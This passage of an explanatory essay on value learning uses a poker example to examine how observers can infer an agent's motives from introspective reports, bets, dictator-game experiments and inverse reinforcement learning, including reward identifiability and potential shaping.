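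In another experiment, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and believed they had held it all along. If Alice's feelings about Bob changed in the same way overnight, she might sincerely say the next morning that she had called to please him, when she had only wanted the money.

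In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

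Critics have questioned how much these studies prove about introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. The shoppers were reasoning about a choice they had already made rather than observing one as they made it. Other psychologists complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of data from one of the supporting experiments also found that participants did have some access to their reasons.

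The evidence about changed feelings is also weaker than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed studies in which an experimental treatment changed people's behaviour. In most of them, the treatment made no significant difference to what people said they felt, but this may only mean that the questions were crude. When Nisbett and Wilson asked other researchers how closely answers and behaviour were correlated, only three could supply the figures, and all three correlations were close to zero.

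How much the observer can learn by asking Alice depends heavily on the question. Alice can know that she wants Bob without knowing whether it is because of his jokes or his confidence, so she may be able to answer "What do you want?" even if she can't answer "Why do you want it?" But "Why did you call?" is a question about a cause. If Alice wants both Bob and the money, she may know this and still not know which desire made her call. If she answers by working out which motive would make most sense, she is making the same kind of inference the observer has already tried.

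Alice may also prefer not to know what she wants. Wilson and Dunn (2004) write in *Self-Knowledge* that people often try to block out unwanted thoughts. Rewarding Alice for honesty won't reveal what she wants if she has convinced herself that she only came to play cards.

### Questions with nothing at stake

Hypothetical questions are cheaper to ask than real choices are to set up, and they can cover situations that may never arise. But people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined the results of 28 studies that measured both what people said they would pay for something and what they or similar people paid when the offer was real. The median ratio of stated to actual amounts was 1.35. The mean was 2.6, because a few of the ratios were much larger.

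An observer could try to correct for this by dividing Alice's answer by 1.35. If she says that she would give up 200 chips for an hour with Bob, the corrected figure is about 148. This might work reasonably well for the average of a large group, but the ratio varies so much between studies that it is little use for correcting one person's answer. The gap also doesn't show why Alice exaggerated. She may have wanted to sound romantic, or she may not have thought about what else she could do with the chips.

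### Questions that change what the agent wants

Armstrong's proposed way of learning human values relies heavily on what he calls one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions about imagined situations. People answer them as they are now, before the conversation has had much chance to change their minds. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone how much they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and go up if the question accurately describes the violin as "handmade".

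That average may not be the best estimate of what the violin is worth to this person. If the observer asked less often in the evening than at other times, they should give the evening answers more weight. The person might think that their evening self has better judgement, that they care about craftsmanship, or that the word "handmade" just gives them a brief warm feeling. The answers alone don't show which is true.

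All of this assumes that the observer can ask any number of questions without earlier ones affecting the person's later answers. Armstrong thinks that in practice one or two questions would change the person's attitude to the violin and taint any further answers. He suggests learning how the person values things in general, such as whether they are more generous in the evening, and using this to interpret a single answer about the violin.

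A commenter, tailcalled, asked whether the later answers are really the tainted ones. People's opinions usually improve with more thought. If the observer wants to help Alice decide what to do next, her considered answer may well be more useful. But if the observer wants to know why she called an hour ago, the relevant preference is the one she had then, and ten minutes of careful questioning might replace it with a more sensible one.

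### What a lie can reveal

Armstrong has also suggested that lies can provide evidence about values. People who claim values they don't hold often grimace and hesitate in the same way as people who lie about facts. He proposes training a program to recognise lies about facts, where someone can check the truth, and then using it on what people say about their values.

Suppose all Bob-seekers and money-seekers say "money", so the answer alone doesn't distinguish them. The program flags this answer as a lie for 80 per cent of the Bob-seekers and 20 per cent of the money-seekers. If it flags Alice's answer, the probability that she wants Bob rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

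This works only if lying about values resembles lying about facts, an assumption Armstrong makes explicit. We have no independent record of people's values to test the program against, and it could easily mistake embarrassment for dishonesty. A money-seeker might blush just because somebody mentioned Bob. The program would also miss sincere mistakes, because someone who is sure they care about animals but never acts like it isn't lying.

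### Asking about the cards

If Alice won't admit what she wants, perhaps she will say what she thought of Bob's hand. She called either because she thought she was ahead and wanted money, or because she thought she was behind and wanted Bob. If she answers honestly, we can tell which, assuming she knew what she was doing.

But a Bob-seeker who understands this will say she thought she was ahead. Suppose the two motives are equally likely, money-seekers answer honestly, and half of the Bob-seekers lie. If Alice says she thought she was ahead, the odds are 2 to 1 that she wants money. If all the Bob-seekers lie, the odds stay even. Asking about beliefs is therefore better than asking about motives only if people lie about their beliefs less often. Poker players may not, because they also have good reasons to hide how they judge a hand.

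The observer can compare Alice's beliefs with the facts, but nothing in the cards could contradict a claim about what she wants. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* discusses what would justify treating a number inside Alice's decision process as her estimate of Bob's cards. One good sign would be that the number changed in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his hand. The observer could apply the same test to what she says. If Alice claims to read Bob's confidence as a sign of strength, but keeps giving the same estimates after he has been caught bluffing ten times, the observer should doubt that her claim describes what she believes.

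Asking about beliefs works best when people have little reason to lie about them, as in the Dutch study of proposers' expectations. Che and colleagues describe another example from New Haven, Connecticut, where the assignment rule is similar to Boston's. Adam Kapor and colleagues asked families there how likely they thought each school was to admit their child, and used the answers to work out which preferences would explain the families' lists. Many families were badly mistaken about their chances. An analyst who assumed that they knew the true odds would have misread these mistakes as unusual tastes.

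The method assumes that every family chose the best list given its beliefs, so the analyst attributes any list that looks wrong to a mistaken belief, never to a mistake in choosing. The Israeli applicants show the risk of this assumption. No belief about the chances of getting in makes it worthwhile to rank an unfunded place above a funded one, so an analyst who assumed that they had chosen well would have to conclude that they didn't want the money.

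## Giving the agent more ways to act

Alice can lie about Bob's cards without losing chips, but she would expect to do worse by betting against her own opinion of them. Suppose Carol, a player who has already folded, lets Alice choose one of two free tickets while Bob isn't looking. One pays 20 chips if Alice has the better hand, and the other pays 10 chips if Bob does. Carol will check both hands afterwards, even if Alice folds.

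If Alice thinks she has a 0.98 chance of winning, she expects the ticket on her own hand to pay 19.6 chips on average and the ticket on Bob's to pay 0.2. If she thinks her chance is 0.2, she expects 4 and 8. The tickets are equally good at a probability of 1/3, above which a call makes money on average. So if she wants Carol's chips, her choice of ticket shows whether she expects a call to make money. We can then tell from her call or fold whether she wants to make money on the hand.

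| | Takes the ticket on her own hand | Takes the ticket on Bob's hand |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Thinks she is ahead and wants money | Thinks she is behind and wants Bob |
| Folds | Thinks she is ahead and wants Bob | Thinks she is behind and wants money |

The tickets separate all four Alices because chips from Carol cost Bob nothing. In the hand, Alice can please Bob only by losing money to him, but with a ticket she can take Carol's money and please him too. Even if a chip from Carol matters only a hundredth as much to her as a chip lost to Bob, she will still take the better ticket.

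Armstrong objected that a realistic model with more actions would also need more motives and beliefs, though he grants in *Poker example* that the extra actions alone would probably make Alice's preferences clear. A private bet is enough to make them clear if Alice is one of the four versions he started from.

### How the bet can fail

The bet stops revealing what Alice wants if Bob can see it. For the Alice who wants Bob and thinks she is behind, the ticket on Bob's hand is worth 4 chips more, but if he sees her call and bet against herself, he will realise that she is letting him win. If she values a chip from Carol at a tenth of a chip lost to Bob, the better ticket gains her only the equivalent of 0.4 chips lost to Bob, and she will probably give that up to keep her secret. She then calls and takes the ticket on her own hand, as a confident money-seeker would.

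The Alice who wants Bob and thinks she is ahead has to hide that she is folding on purpose, so she takes the ticket on Bob's hand and looks like a worried money-seeker. The observer again has two explanations for a call and two for a fold. Carol could make the prizes a hundred times larger, so that honesty is worth 40 instead of 0.4, but Bob is more likely to notice a bet of that size.

The bet also partly fails if a Bob-seeker doesn't care about money. She then has no reason to prefer either ticket, so we can assume she picks one at random. If both motives and both beliefs were equally likely at the start, and the agent calls and picks the ticket on her own hand, the odds are 2 to 1 that she wants money. Only a Bob-seeker would call and pick the ticket on Bob's hand. The observer therefore still learns more than from the call alone.

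If Alice wanted to lose chips to everybody, and not just to Bob, the bet would not reveal it. Thinking she had the worse hand, she would call and then take the ticket on that hand, expecting it to lose. A money-seeker who was confident of having the better hand would do the same.

### Bets that reveal mistakes

Carol's tickets show only whether Alice's belief is above or below 1/3. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, adapt the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure to find her exact belief. Alice names a number q between 0 and 1, and a machine draws another number, r, at random. If r is below q, she wins a dollar with probability 1 − r when her hand is better, and nothing when Bob's is. Otherwise, she wins a dollar with probability r when Bob's hand is better, and nothing when hers is.

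If she thinks her chance of having the better hand is p, the bet on herself wins the dollar with probability p(1 − r), and the bet on Bob wins it with probability (1 − p)r. The bet on herself is better whenever r is below p, so her best answer is p. The prize is always one dollar, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter as long as she prefers a better chance of winning it.

This supplies the equation the observer lacked with only a record of calls. Once the observer has worked out p from her bets, knowing that she calls 73 times in a hundred is enough to work out how much she likes or dislikes chips.

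Köszegi and Rabin want to use such bets to study people who make mistakes. They first assume just enough about a person's preferences for her bets to reveal her beliefs. Often they need to assume little more than that she likes money. They then compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, they look for a theory of the mistake that also explains her behaviour elsewhere, and use it to work out what she wants.

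In their main example, a person who has seen no flips of a fair coin names 0.5 as the probability of tails. After six heads in a row she names 0.55, and after six tails she names 0.45. Köszegi and Rabin think it far more plausible that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads, than that she simply enjoys betting on a change.

Now suppose that after six heads she prefers a bet that gives her blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads to the reverse bet. After six tails, she prefers the reverse. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, she wants blueberries on the side she thinks more likely, so she must like them better. If she just enjoys betting on a change, her choices don't show which berry she prefers. An observer who recognises the mistake therefore learns more about her preferences than one who insists that she is rational.

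Köszegi and Rabin admit that this method needs assumptions that no action can test. The observer has to assume that a dollar is worth the same to the agent whether the coin lands heads or tails, but someone who valued the dollar differently in each case could make all the same bets. They argue that ordinary economics also relies on untestable assumptions, and that this one is very easy to accept.

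The method could also help explain why small investors trade so often. Barber and Odean found that the costs of this trading take a substantial part of their returns. These investors may enjoy trading, or they may be wrong about which shares will do well. Köszegi and Rabin suggest asking them to bet on the shares they have just bought. If they bet that those shares will beat the others, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

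But a bet can show that someone is mistaken without showing why. Suppose a pregnant woman bets that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and then asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she wanted all along to do without an anaesthetic and lost her resolve.

Another problem with bets on one's own behaviour is that a person can use them to change what she will do, when the observer only wanted to find out what she would do. Someone who exercises one evening in four and watches television on the other three might still bet that she will exercise, because the bet gives her a reason to do it. Köszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to measure what she believes she will do in such cases.

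### When money is worth more after a win

It is hard to see why a dollar's value would depend on a coin, but it could easily depend on who wins a poker hand. If Alice wants Bob's company and wins the hand, she probably won't get it, and Carol's chips will be her consolation. If she loses, she will have Bob's company and may hardly think about chips. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that money is worth more to her if one event happens than if another does.

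Suppose a chip is worth twice as much to Alice when she wins, and she thinks each hand equally likely to be better. A bet on herself pays off half the time, but in circumstances where the payoff counts double. She will therefore bet like someone who thinks the odds are 2 to 1 in her favour. More generally, if a chip is worth k times as much to her when she wins, the number she names in Köszegi and Rabin's procedure is

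q = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p).

For the Alice who puts her chance at 0.2, a k of 2 makes q equal to 1/3, the one belief at which calling and folding are equally good. An observer who took q to be her real belief could not explain why she calls more often than she folds. If k is 3, q is about 0.43, and the observer would conclude that she calls because she expects to make money, when she is trying to lose it. Carol's tickets also fail once k is above 2, because this Alice then prefers the ticket on her own hand.

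Strong beliefs are harder to disguise. The Alice who puts her chance at 0.98 would switch to the ticket on Bob's hand only if a chip were worth about a hundredth as much to her after a win as after a loss. The observer can rule that out without knowing k exactly.

Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge the problem at the end of their chapter. An investor with money in the stock market is poorer when it falls and probably values an extra dollar more then, so her bets on the market reflect her needs as well as her beliefs. This affects their proposal for studying small investors, but it should push those investors to bet against the shares they own, as insurance. If they bet on their shares anyway, that is even better evidence that they expect the shares to do well.

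Baccelli (2015) gives the most thorough treatment of the difficulty in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* He discusses a case from letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard account of how to infer beliefs from bets. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his professional opinion, and a decision theorist tries to get it by watching how he bets.

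Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die. If her death would make him enjoy every dollar half as much, he will bet as though she were twice as likely to live as to die. If it would make money worthless to him, he will bet as though she were certain to live. In both cases his bets are consistent with one another, so the theorist can't tell from them that they misrepresent his opinion.

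Other reactions do show up in betting behaviour. Baccelli imagines that grief would make Mr Smith more cautious, so that x dollars would be worth the square root of x to him if his wife died. He would then bet on her survival for a prize of 100 dollars, because 100 is more than 10, but on her death for a prize of 25 cents, because 0.5 is more than 0.25. A theorist who saw his choice change with the size of the prize would know that something was wrong. The theorist would also know this if Mr Smith would respond to her death by taking a vow of poverty and would rather not have the money, because he would then prefer a bet on something impossible to a bet on her death.

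Baccelli concludes that choices alone cannot reveal what someone believes about an event he can't influence. The theorist would also need to know, for example, how Mr Smith compares having 100 dollars and a living wife with having nothing and a dead wife. Nobody can offer him that choice, so the theorist has to ask him, and he may not answer truthfully. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, however, Baccelli (2019) later argued that the problem can be solved even for events the person can't influence.

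*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) proposes a way around this problem that uses only bets. A woman's husband is paralysed, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered. He is in a drug trial, with a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. She bets on whether he received the drug, not on whether he recovers. One set of bets counts only if he recovers, and another counts only if he doesn't. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the bet turns out.

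Suppose these bets show that she would think it 80 per cent likely that he had received the drug if he recovered, and 40 per cent likely if he didn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks recovery is, these figures must average to 50 per cent, the chance she knows he had of receiving the drug, so she must think recovery 25 per cent likely overall. By Bayes' rule, she thinks recovery 10 per cent likely if he received the placebo, which is how likely she would have thought it without the trial.

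The calculation assumes that she cares only about his health, not which treatment he had, that a placebo wouldn't change her estimate, and that she accepts the 50 per cent figure. Tsakas acknowledges that none of her choices could confirm these assumptions. But they are much easier to defend than the assumption that money would mean the same to her whether or not her husband could walk. He also points out that some stakes are harmless. If winning the hand simply makes Alice happier by a fixed amount, she gets that happiness whichever ticket she holds, so her bets don't change.

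### Dictators who can also take

A private bet with Carol doesn't change the poker hand, but sometimes a new option changes how people choose between the old ones. The best evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide the money.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, paired students at the University of Maryland and gave each of them 5 dollars. One student in each pair, the dictator, received another 5 dollars and could pass on as much of it as they liked. In this version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. In another version, dictators could also take 1 dollar from the other student, and only 35 per cent gave. When dictators could take up to 5 dollars, 10 per cent gave, and the median dictator took 4.50.

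Fehr and Schmidt's formula for people who dislike inequality can't explain this. If a dictator's dislike of being ahead is strong enough to make giving worthwhile, giving should be worthwhile whether or not the rules also allow taking. So the same people should give the same amount in every version.

List speculates that dictators infer what people expect of them from the options they are given. In the ordinary game, someone in authority hands the dictator money and asks whether she would like to share it, and giving nothing is the most selfish thing she can do. When she can also take the other student's money, giving nothing looks fairly restrained.

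In a fourth version, the students earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity. Dictators could again take up to 5 dollars, but only 28 per cent took anything and 66 per cent left the money as it was. Since most dictators took nothing when the other student had worked for the money, the option to take doesn't simply bring out people's greed.

In experiments run before List's, Bardsley (2008, *Dictator game giving*) also found that a taking option could reverse people's generosity. He suspects that much of the giving in the ordinary game is an artefact of the experiment, because participants look to the rules for clues about how to behave. He also considers the alternative that people value an option differently depending on what else they could have done.

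Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, tested another explanation, that dictators aren't sure whose money it is and take permission to keep it all as a sign that it is theirs. To remove the doubt, the researchers had some pairs earn the money first, with both players doing the same task for the same pay. The share of dictators who gave fell about as much with the task (from 71 to 36 per cent) as without it (from 74 to 34 per cent). The participants were Danish adults of all ages, playing anonymously over the internet, so the effect isn't limited to students with an experimenter in the room.

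Cappelen and colleagues are left with two explanations. Dictators may give partly to show that they aren't entirely selfish, or they may follow a social norm that depends on which options they have. If the first is right, they must have been showing this largely to themselves, since neither the other player nor the researchers knew who they were.

People can remain generous when given the option to take, if they care enough about the recipient. Livingston and Rasulmukhamedov (2023), in *On the interpretation of giving in dictator games when the recipient is a charity*, reproduced the usual fall in giving to an anonymous partner when taking was allowed. But when the recipient was a charity, dictators gave just as often and in similar amounts whether or not they could take from it, and their most common choice was to donate everything.

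In *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) tried to make the game more like asking for help. In their experiment with 288 Czech students, some recipients chose whether to enter the game, while a random device decided for the others.

| Experiment | Dictators who gave when they could only give | Dictators who gave when they could also take |
|---|---|---|
| List | 71% | 35% (up to 1 dollar), 10% (up to 5 dollars) |
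| Cappelen and colleagues, money not earned | 74% | 34% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, money earned | 71% | 36% |
| Abraham and Krčál, random entry | 64% | 42% |
| Abraham and Krčál, voluntary entry | 50% | 43% |

Abraham and Krčál suggest that voluntary entry makes giving less sensitive to the options, and so a better measure of altruism. Their evidence is weak, because each version had fewer than 40 dictators and the difference between the two falls in giving (22 points and 7) is not statistically significant. The smaller fall also comes from less giving at the start. When dictators could take, they gave about equally often whether or not the recipient had chosen to play.

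### The option not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tried a different kind of addition in an experiment published in 2007. Dictators could take 6 dollars and leave the other person 1, or take 5 and leave 5. Only 27 per cent took the 6 dollars. In a second version, dictators saw their own two amounts, which were unchanged, but not the other person's. The other person's amounts were either the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the 6 dollars was best for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out, at no cost.

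Dictators who clicked and found the original amounts faced the same choice as before. Yet among all dictators whose game had those amounts, whether or not they clicked, 63 per cent now took the 6 dollars. Many had avoided learning how their choice would affect the other person.

Only 35 people contributed to that comparison, but the result has been replicated. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 213 people, who made the choice both with and without full information. The share taking the 6 dollars rose from 17 to 55 per cent, almost the same increase as in the original.

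The recipient in this experiment was a local children's hospital, and many people stopped giving when they could avoid knowing what they were doing. In Livingston and Rasulmukhamedov's experiment, people kept giving to charity when they could take from it instead. The comparison is rough because the sums and procedures differed, but it suggests that people may keep acting on a motive when given one extra option and stop when given a different one.

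New options can change what people believe. Ahumada and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Di Tella and colleagues, in which an allocator and a partner started with ten tokens each. The partner could secretly accept a payment that made everyone's tokens worth less. Some allocators could move up to two tokens between the accounts, and others up to eight. The partners didn't know which limit applied, so it couldn't have affected how honest they were.

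In the original experiment, allocators who could move eight tokens were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the payment. In the replication the gap was 22.5 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Presumably it is easier to take eight tokens from somebody if you think they have cheated you. Paying allocators for correct guesses evidently didn't prevent the gap. An observer who gives Alice a new way to profit from being right about Bob should therefore consider whether this has changed her beliefs.

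Ahumada and colleagues found no sign that some people are generally prone to making excuses. People who avoided information were no more likely than others to use a convenient belief, or a small risk that their donation would come to nothing, as a reason to be selfish. These results therefore offer no way to identify excuse-prone people and discount their good behaviour.

### Exposed motives and changed meanings

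These experiments can be interpreted in two ways. Perhaps dictators had been giving because giving nothing looked mean, and they stopped once the new option gave them a less obvious way to keep the money. In that case, the option exposed a motive they already had. Or the new option may have changed what keeping the money meant, because people may care about the difference between keeping their own money when they could have taken someone else's and keeping it when they could only have shared it.

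The hidden-information experiment fits the first reading best. A dictator who wanted the other person to have 5 dollars could have made sure of it with a free click. Some people may have skipped the click out of haste, but many would have had to do so to double the share of selfish choices.

Abraham and Krčál have evidence for the second explanation. They asked dictators what they thought the recipient expected. With random entry, the average answer was a gain of about 1 euro when dictators could only give, and a loss of about 70 cents when they could also take. Giving nothing would therefore disappoint the recipient in the first game but pleasantly surprise the recipient in the second, although no money changes hands in either. List's students who earned their money also fit this explanation, because they had the same option to take as the others and mostly didn't use it.

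On either reading, giving in the ordinary dictator game exaggerates how much people care about a stranger's income. If the option to take money exposed a hidden motive, the observer should trust the game that includes that option. But if the option changed the meaning of the act, neither game is more revealing than the other, and the observer has to work out which is more like the situation he wants to predict.

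Offering people every possible set of options would not be enough to reveal what they want. Köszegi and Rabin show this with a deliberately absurd example, in which a person's happiness depends on what she could have had as well as on what she gets. Suppose that painful death is worth 10 to her if she has no alternative, but 0 if she could have chosen cake. Cake is worth 5 if she could have chosen death. Given the choice, she will always choose cake, yet she would be better off if somebody imposed death on her.

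The observer can't discover this by asking her to choose between "death only" and "cake or death". Both outcomes are still open to her while she makes that choice, so she again picks "cake or death" so that she can have the cake. Everyone rightly dismisses this possibility, but Köszegi and Rabin point out that we rely on common sense to do so, since no record of her choices could rule it out.

*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) gives a more realistic case, in which two people share whenever they can. One shares because it makes her happy, and the other because she would feel guilty if she didn't. The second would be happier if sharing were impossible.

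An extra option can provide some evidence here. Ahumada and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Dana and others in which some people paid to leave a dictator game quietly. Someone who enjoys sharing has no reason to pay to leave. But the test would miss a person who felt as guilty about leaving as about keeping the money, so staying is weaker evidence of generosity than leaving is of guilt.

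Alice may also think differently about a call if she knows that she can bet against herself at the same time. Carol can avoid this by offering the tickets only after Alice has called, as long as Alice didn't expect them. But by then Alice will have 150 more chips if she wins the hand than if she loses it, so another chip may no longer be worth the same to her in both cases.

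## Whether more situations and more detail narrow the answer

Carol's tickets separate the four Alices, but a realistic list of Alices would be much longer. Because new actions bring new beliefs and motives, Armstrong concludes in *Poker example* that it is "not clear" whether a more realistic description would make her motive easier to find. The answer depends on how fast the list grows compared with the observer's ability to shorten it, and we can count both.

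### Counting possible Alices

Suppose each hypothesis, meaning a combination of beliefs and motives, predicts exactly one action in each situation. Alice's choice can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same action, so if she has k actions to choose from, it sorts the hypotheses into at most k groups. If the observer sees her in m situations with k actions in each, there are at most kᵐ possible records of her choices, and so at most kᵐ groups.

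The original hand has two actions and four hypotheses, so one choice could never separate them all. Adding a raise makes three actions, which is still too few. Two situations with two actions each allow four groups, and the hand and Carol's tickets together reach that limit. Playing the same hand twice would also allow four groups on paper, but Alice would do the same thing both times and the observer would be left with two. A new situation helps only if hypotheses that agreed before now disagree. (If Alice wavers, the observer can use how often she takes each action, but hypotheses that predict the same frequency still stay together.)

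To see what a raise would add, suppose Alice can find another 100 chips, so that raising costs her 150 in all. If Bob folds, she wins the 100 in the pot. If he matches her raise, she wins 200 with the better hand and loses 150 with the worse one. Let f be the chance she gives to his folding, and suppose she thinks it is the same whatever cards he holds. A raise then brings her, on average,

100f + (1 − f)(350p − 150)

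chips, where p is again her estimate of her chance of having the better hand. The sign flips if she wants to lose.

| Alice | Expects Bob never to fold (f = 0) | Thinks he might fold (f = 0.4) | Thinks he probably will (f = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money, thinks she is ahead | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Wants money, thinks she is behind | Folds | Folds | Raises |
| Wants Bob, thinks she is ahead | Folds | Folds | Folds |
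| Wants Bob, thinks she is behind | Raises | Calls | Calls |

If the observer knows that Alice expects Bob never to fold, the extra action is useless, because everyone who used to call now raises. If the observer instead knows that f is 0.6, a single choice reveals her motive, because both money-seekers raise and neither Bob-seeker does. Three actions can't separate all four hypotheses, but an observer who only wants to know her motive just needs to tell the money-seekers from the Bob-seekers.

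If the observer doesn't know f, there are twelve hypotheses. A raise is compatible with five of them, whereas a call in the original hand left only two. But in four of those five, Alice wants money. If all twelve were equally likely at the start, a raise makes it 80 per cent likely that she wants money, a fold makes it 60 per cent likely that she wants Bob, and a call makes it certain that she wants Bob. In the original hand, every action left the odds even. The observer therefore learns more about her motive in the richer version, even though more explanations remain.

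Suppose that half of all money-seekers hate losing and count each lost chip as two. If they think they are behind, they fold even when f is 0.6. With even starting odds on the two motives, a raise now makes money 78 per cent likely instead of 80, and a fold makes Bob 55 per cent likely instead of 60. The observer has to keep the starting odds even deliberately. Treating all eighteen hypotheses as equally likely would make money a two-to-one favourite from the start, simply because the list now contains more kinds of money-seeker.

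Mixed motives lengthen the list of hypotheses without adding any predictions. Money and Bob's goodwill trade one for one in this hand, so a weight of 0.6 on money leads to the same play as a weight of 1, and a weight of 0.4 leads to the same play as zero. Including both mixtures gives each of the twelve original hypotheses a counterpart that predicts the same play, and brings the total to 30. Three choices among three actions can distinguish at most 27 hypotheses, so the observer would need at least four choices. Even then, the observer could not tell the counterparts apart unless some of those choices traded money against Bob's goodwill at a different rate, as the richer game across the room did.

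Armstrong's doubt is justified if every new situation adds a new unknown. Suppose each two-way choice also raises a yes-or-no question about Alice's beliefs, such as whether she trusts Carol to pay. After m choices, the observer can sort the hypotheses into at most 2ᵐ groups, but there are now 4 × 2ᵐ hypotheses, so the observer can never separate them all. If the same few beliefs and motives govern everything she does, however, the number of hypotheses stays fixed while the number of groups can double with each choice. Five well-chosen situations would then be enough to separate 32 hypotheses.

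### When Alice has one plan for the whole evening

The count also assumes that Alice decides what to do in each situation separately. If she makes one plan for the evening, what she does at nine o'clock may depend on what she hopes will happen at midnight. A Bob-seeker who decides to pass for a money-seeker until the last hand will play hard in every hand before it, so twenty hands may reflect only one decision. There are still up to kᵐ possible records, but the observer sees one choice among kᵐ plans, not m separate tests, and both motives may favour the same plan. Carol's tickets have this problem when Bob can see them, because Alice then chooses her ticket to fit the impression her call or fold gives.

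The observer's task is harder if Alice's motives can be about the plan itself. Every possible record then fits an Alice who wanted to do exactly what was recorded. The list of possible motives grows as fast as the list of possible records, and the observer can never rule out that she likes calling for its own sake.

Rawat and Rust give a mathematical version of this explanation. A reward function that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always fits the data perfectly. If Alice calls 73 times in a hundred, a call would be worth −0.31 and a fold −1.31. These rewards predict the next thousand identical hands as well as her real motive would. But they include nothing about cards, money or Bob, so they can't predict what she would do with a worse hand.

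### What a rational agent's behaviour can identify

Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much an observer can learn about an agent that acts rationally except for random variation of a known form. The basic difficulty is again that there are more unknowns than independent observations. With ten situations and three actions in each, unlimited data give 20 independent frequencies, since the three in each situation must add up to one. The reward function contains 30 numbers, and the agent's beliefs about which situation each action leads to contain another 270.

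Researchers often assume that they know those beliefs and the reward for one action in each situation, such as leaving with nothing. That leaves 20 unknown rewards and 20 frequencies, and the frequencies then determine the rewards exactly. But Rawat and Rust warn that a model that assumes the wrong reward for that action fits the data just as perfectly. The mistake shows up only when the model makes wrong predictions about a new environment.

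In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) propose changing the environment instead of adding assumptions. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns only how we write the reward function down. Adding five to every reward, or counting in cents instead of dollars, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment they consider. They also include in this category the agent that doesn't care about anything, since such an agent might do whatever the observer has just seen. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer has chosen.

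In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls shows that the agent does like y. Moving them again shows that it goes to y instead when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, which indicates how the two rewards compare.

If the experimenter can build any environment, a small number of experiments can remove the experimental ambiguity. The experimenter first puts the squares into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other square in its pair. Each round halves the candidates for the best square, and a similar series finds the worst. For each remaining square, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. The experimenter adjusts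 the odds to find where the agent switches, which gives the value of the square. With 1,000 squares, about 27 experiments would locate every value to within 1 per cent of the range.

This doesn't contradict the earlier count, because Amin and Singh assume that each experiment reveals what the agent would do from every square, which amounts to a thousand choices. They also assume that the agent plans perfectly and that the observer knows how each environment works. They compared many ways of guessing the rewards from a single maze, using simulated mazes with 100 squares in which the experimenter could only move walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best guess was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

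Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that, if an agent's choices vary randomly, observing it in two environments is enough to find its rewards up to a constant, as long as its actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The choice of environment matters more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grids that contain the same features in different layouts. A program that learns the reward function in one grid can use it in both, but if it learns in the other, even unlimited feedback leaves an ambiguity that can make it fail when it moves.

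### Changes to a reward function that leave no trace

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data the same. Even unlimited data of that kind cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only in those ways.

One such change is called potential shaping. It attaches a number Φ, the potential, to each situation and adjusts the reward for every step:

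new reward = old reward + γ × (Φ of the next situation) − (Φ of the present one).

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with the present one. Suppose Alice can take a taxi home, which is worth 6 to her, or walk to a bar and then go to a party. The walk is worth 0, the party is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. The route through the bar is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she prefers it to the taxi.

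If the bar has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of zero, the walk to the bar becomes worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the party becomes worth 10 − 5 = 5. The whole evening is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and the taxi is still worth 6. She therefore behaves identically in both versions, although in the first she goes to the bar only to reach the party and in the second she also enjoys the bar. Kang notes that this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is", and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general environments, including continuous ones.

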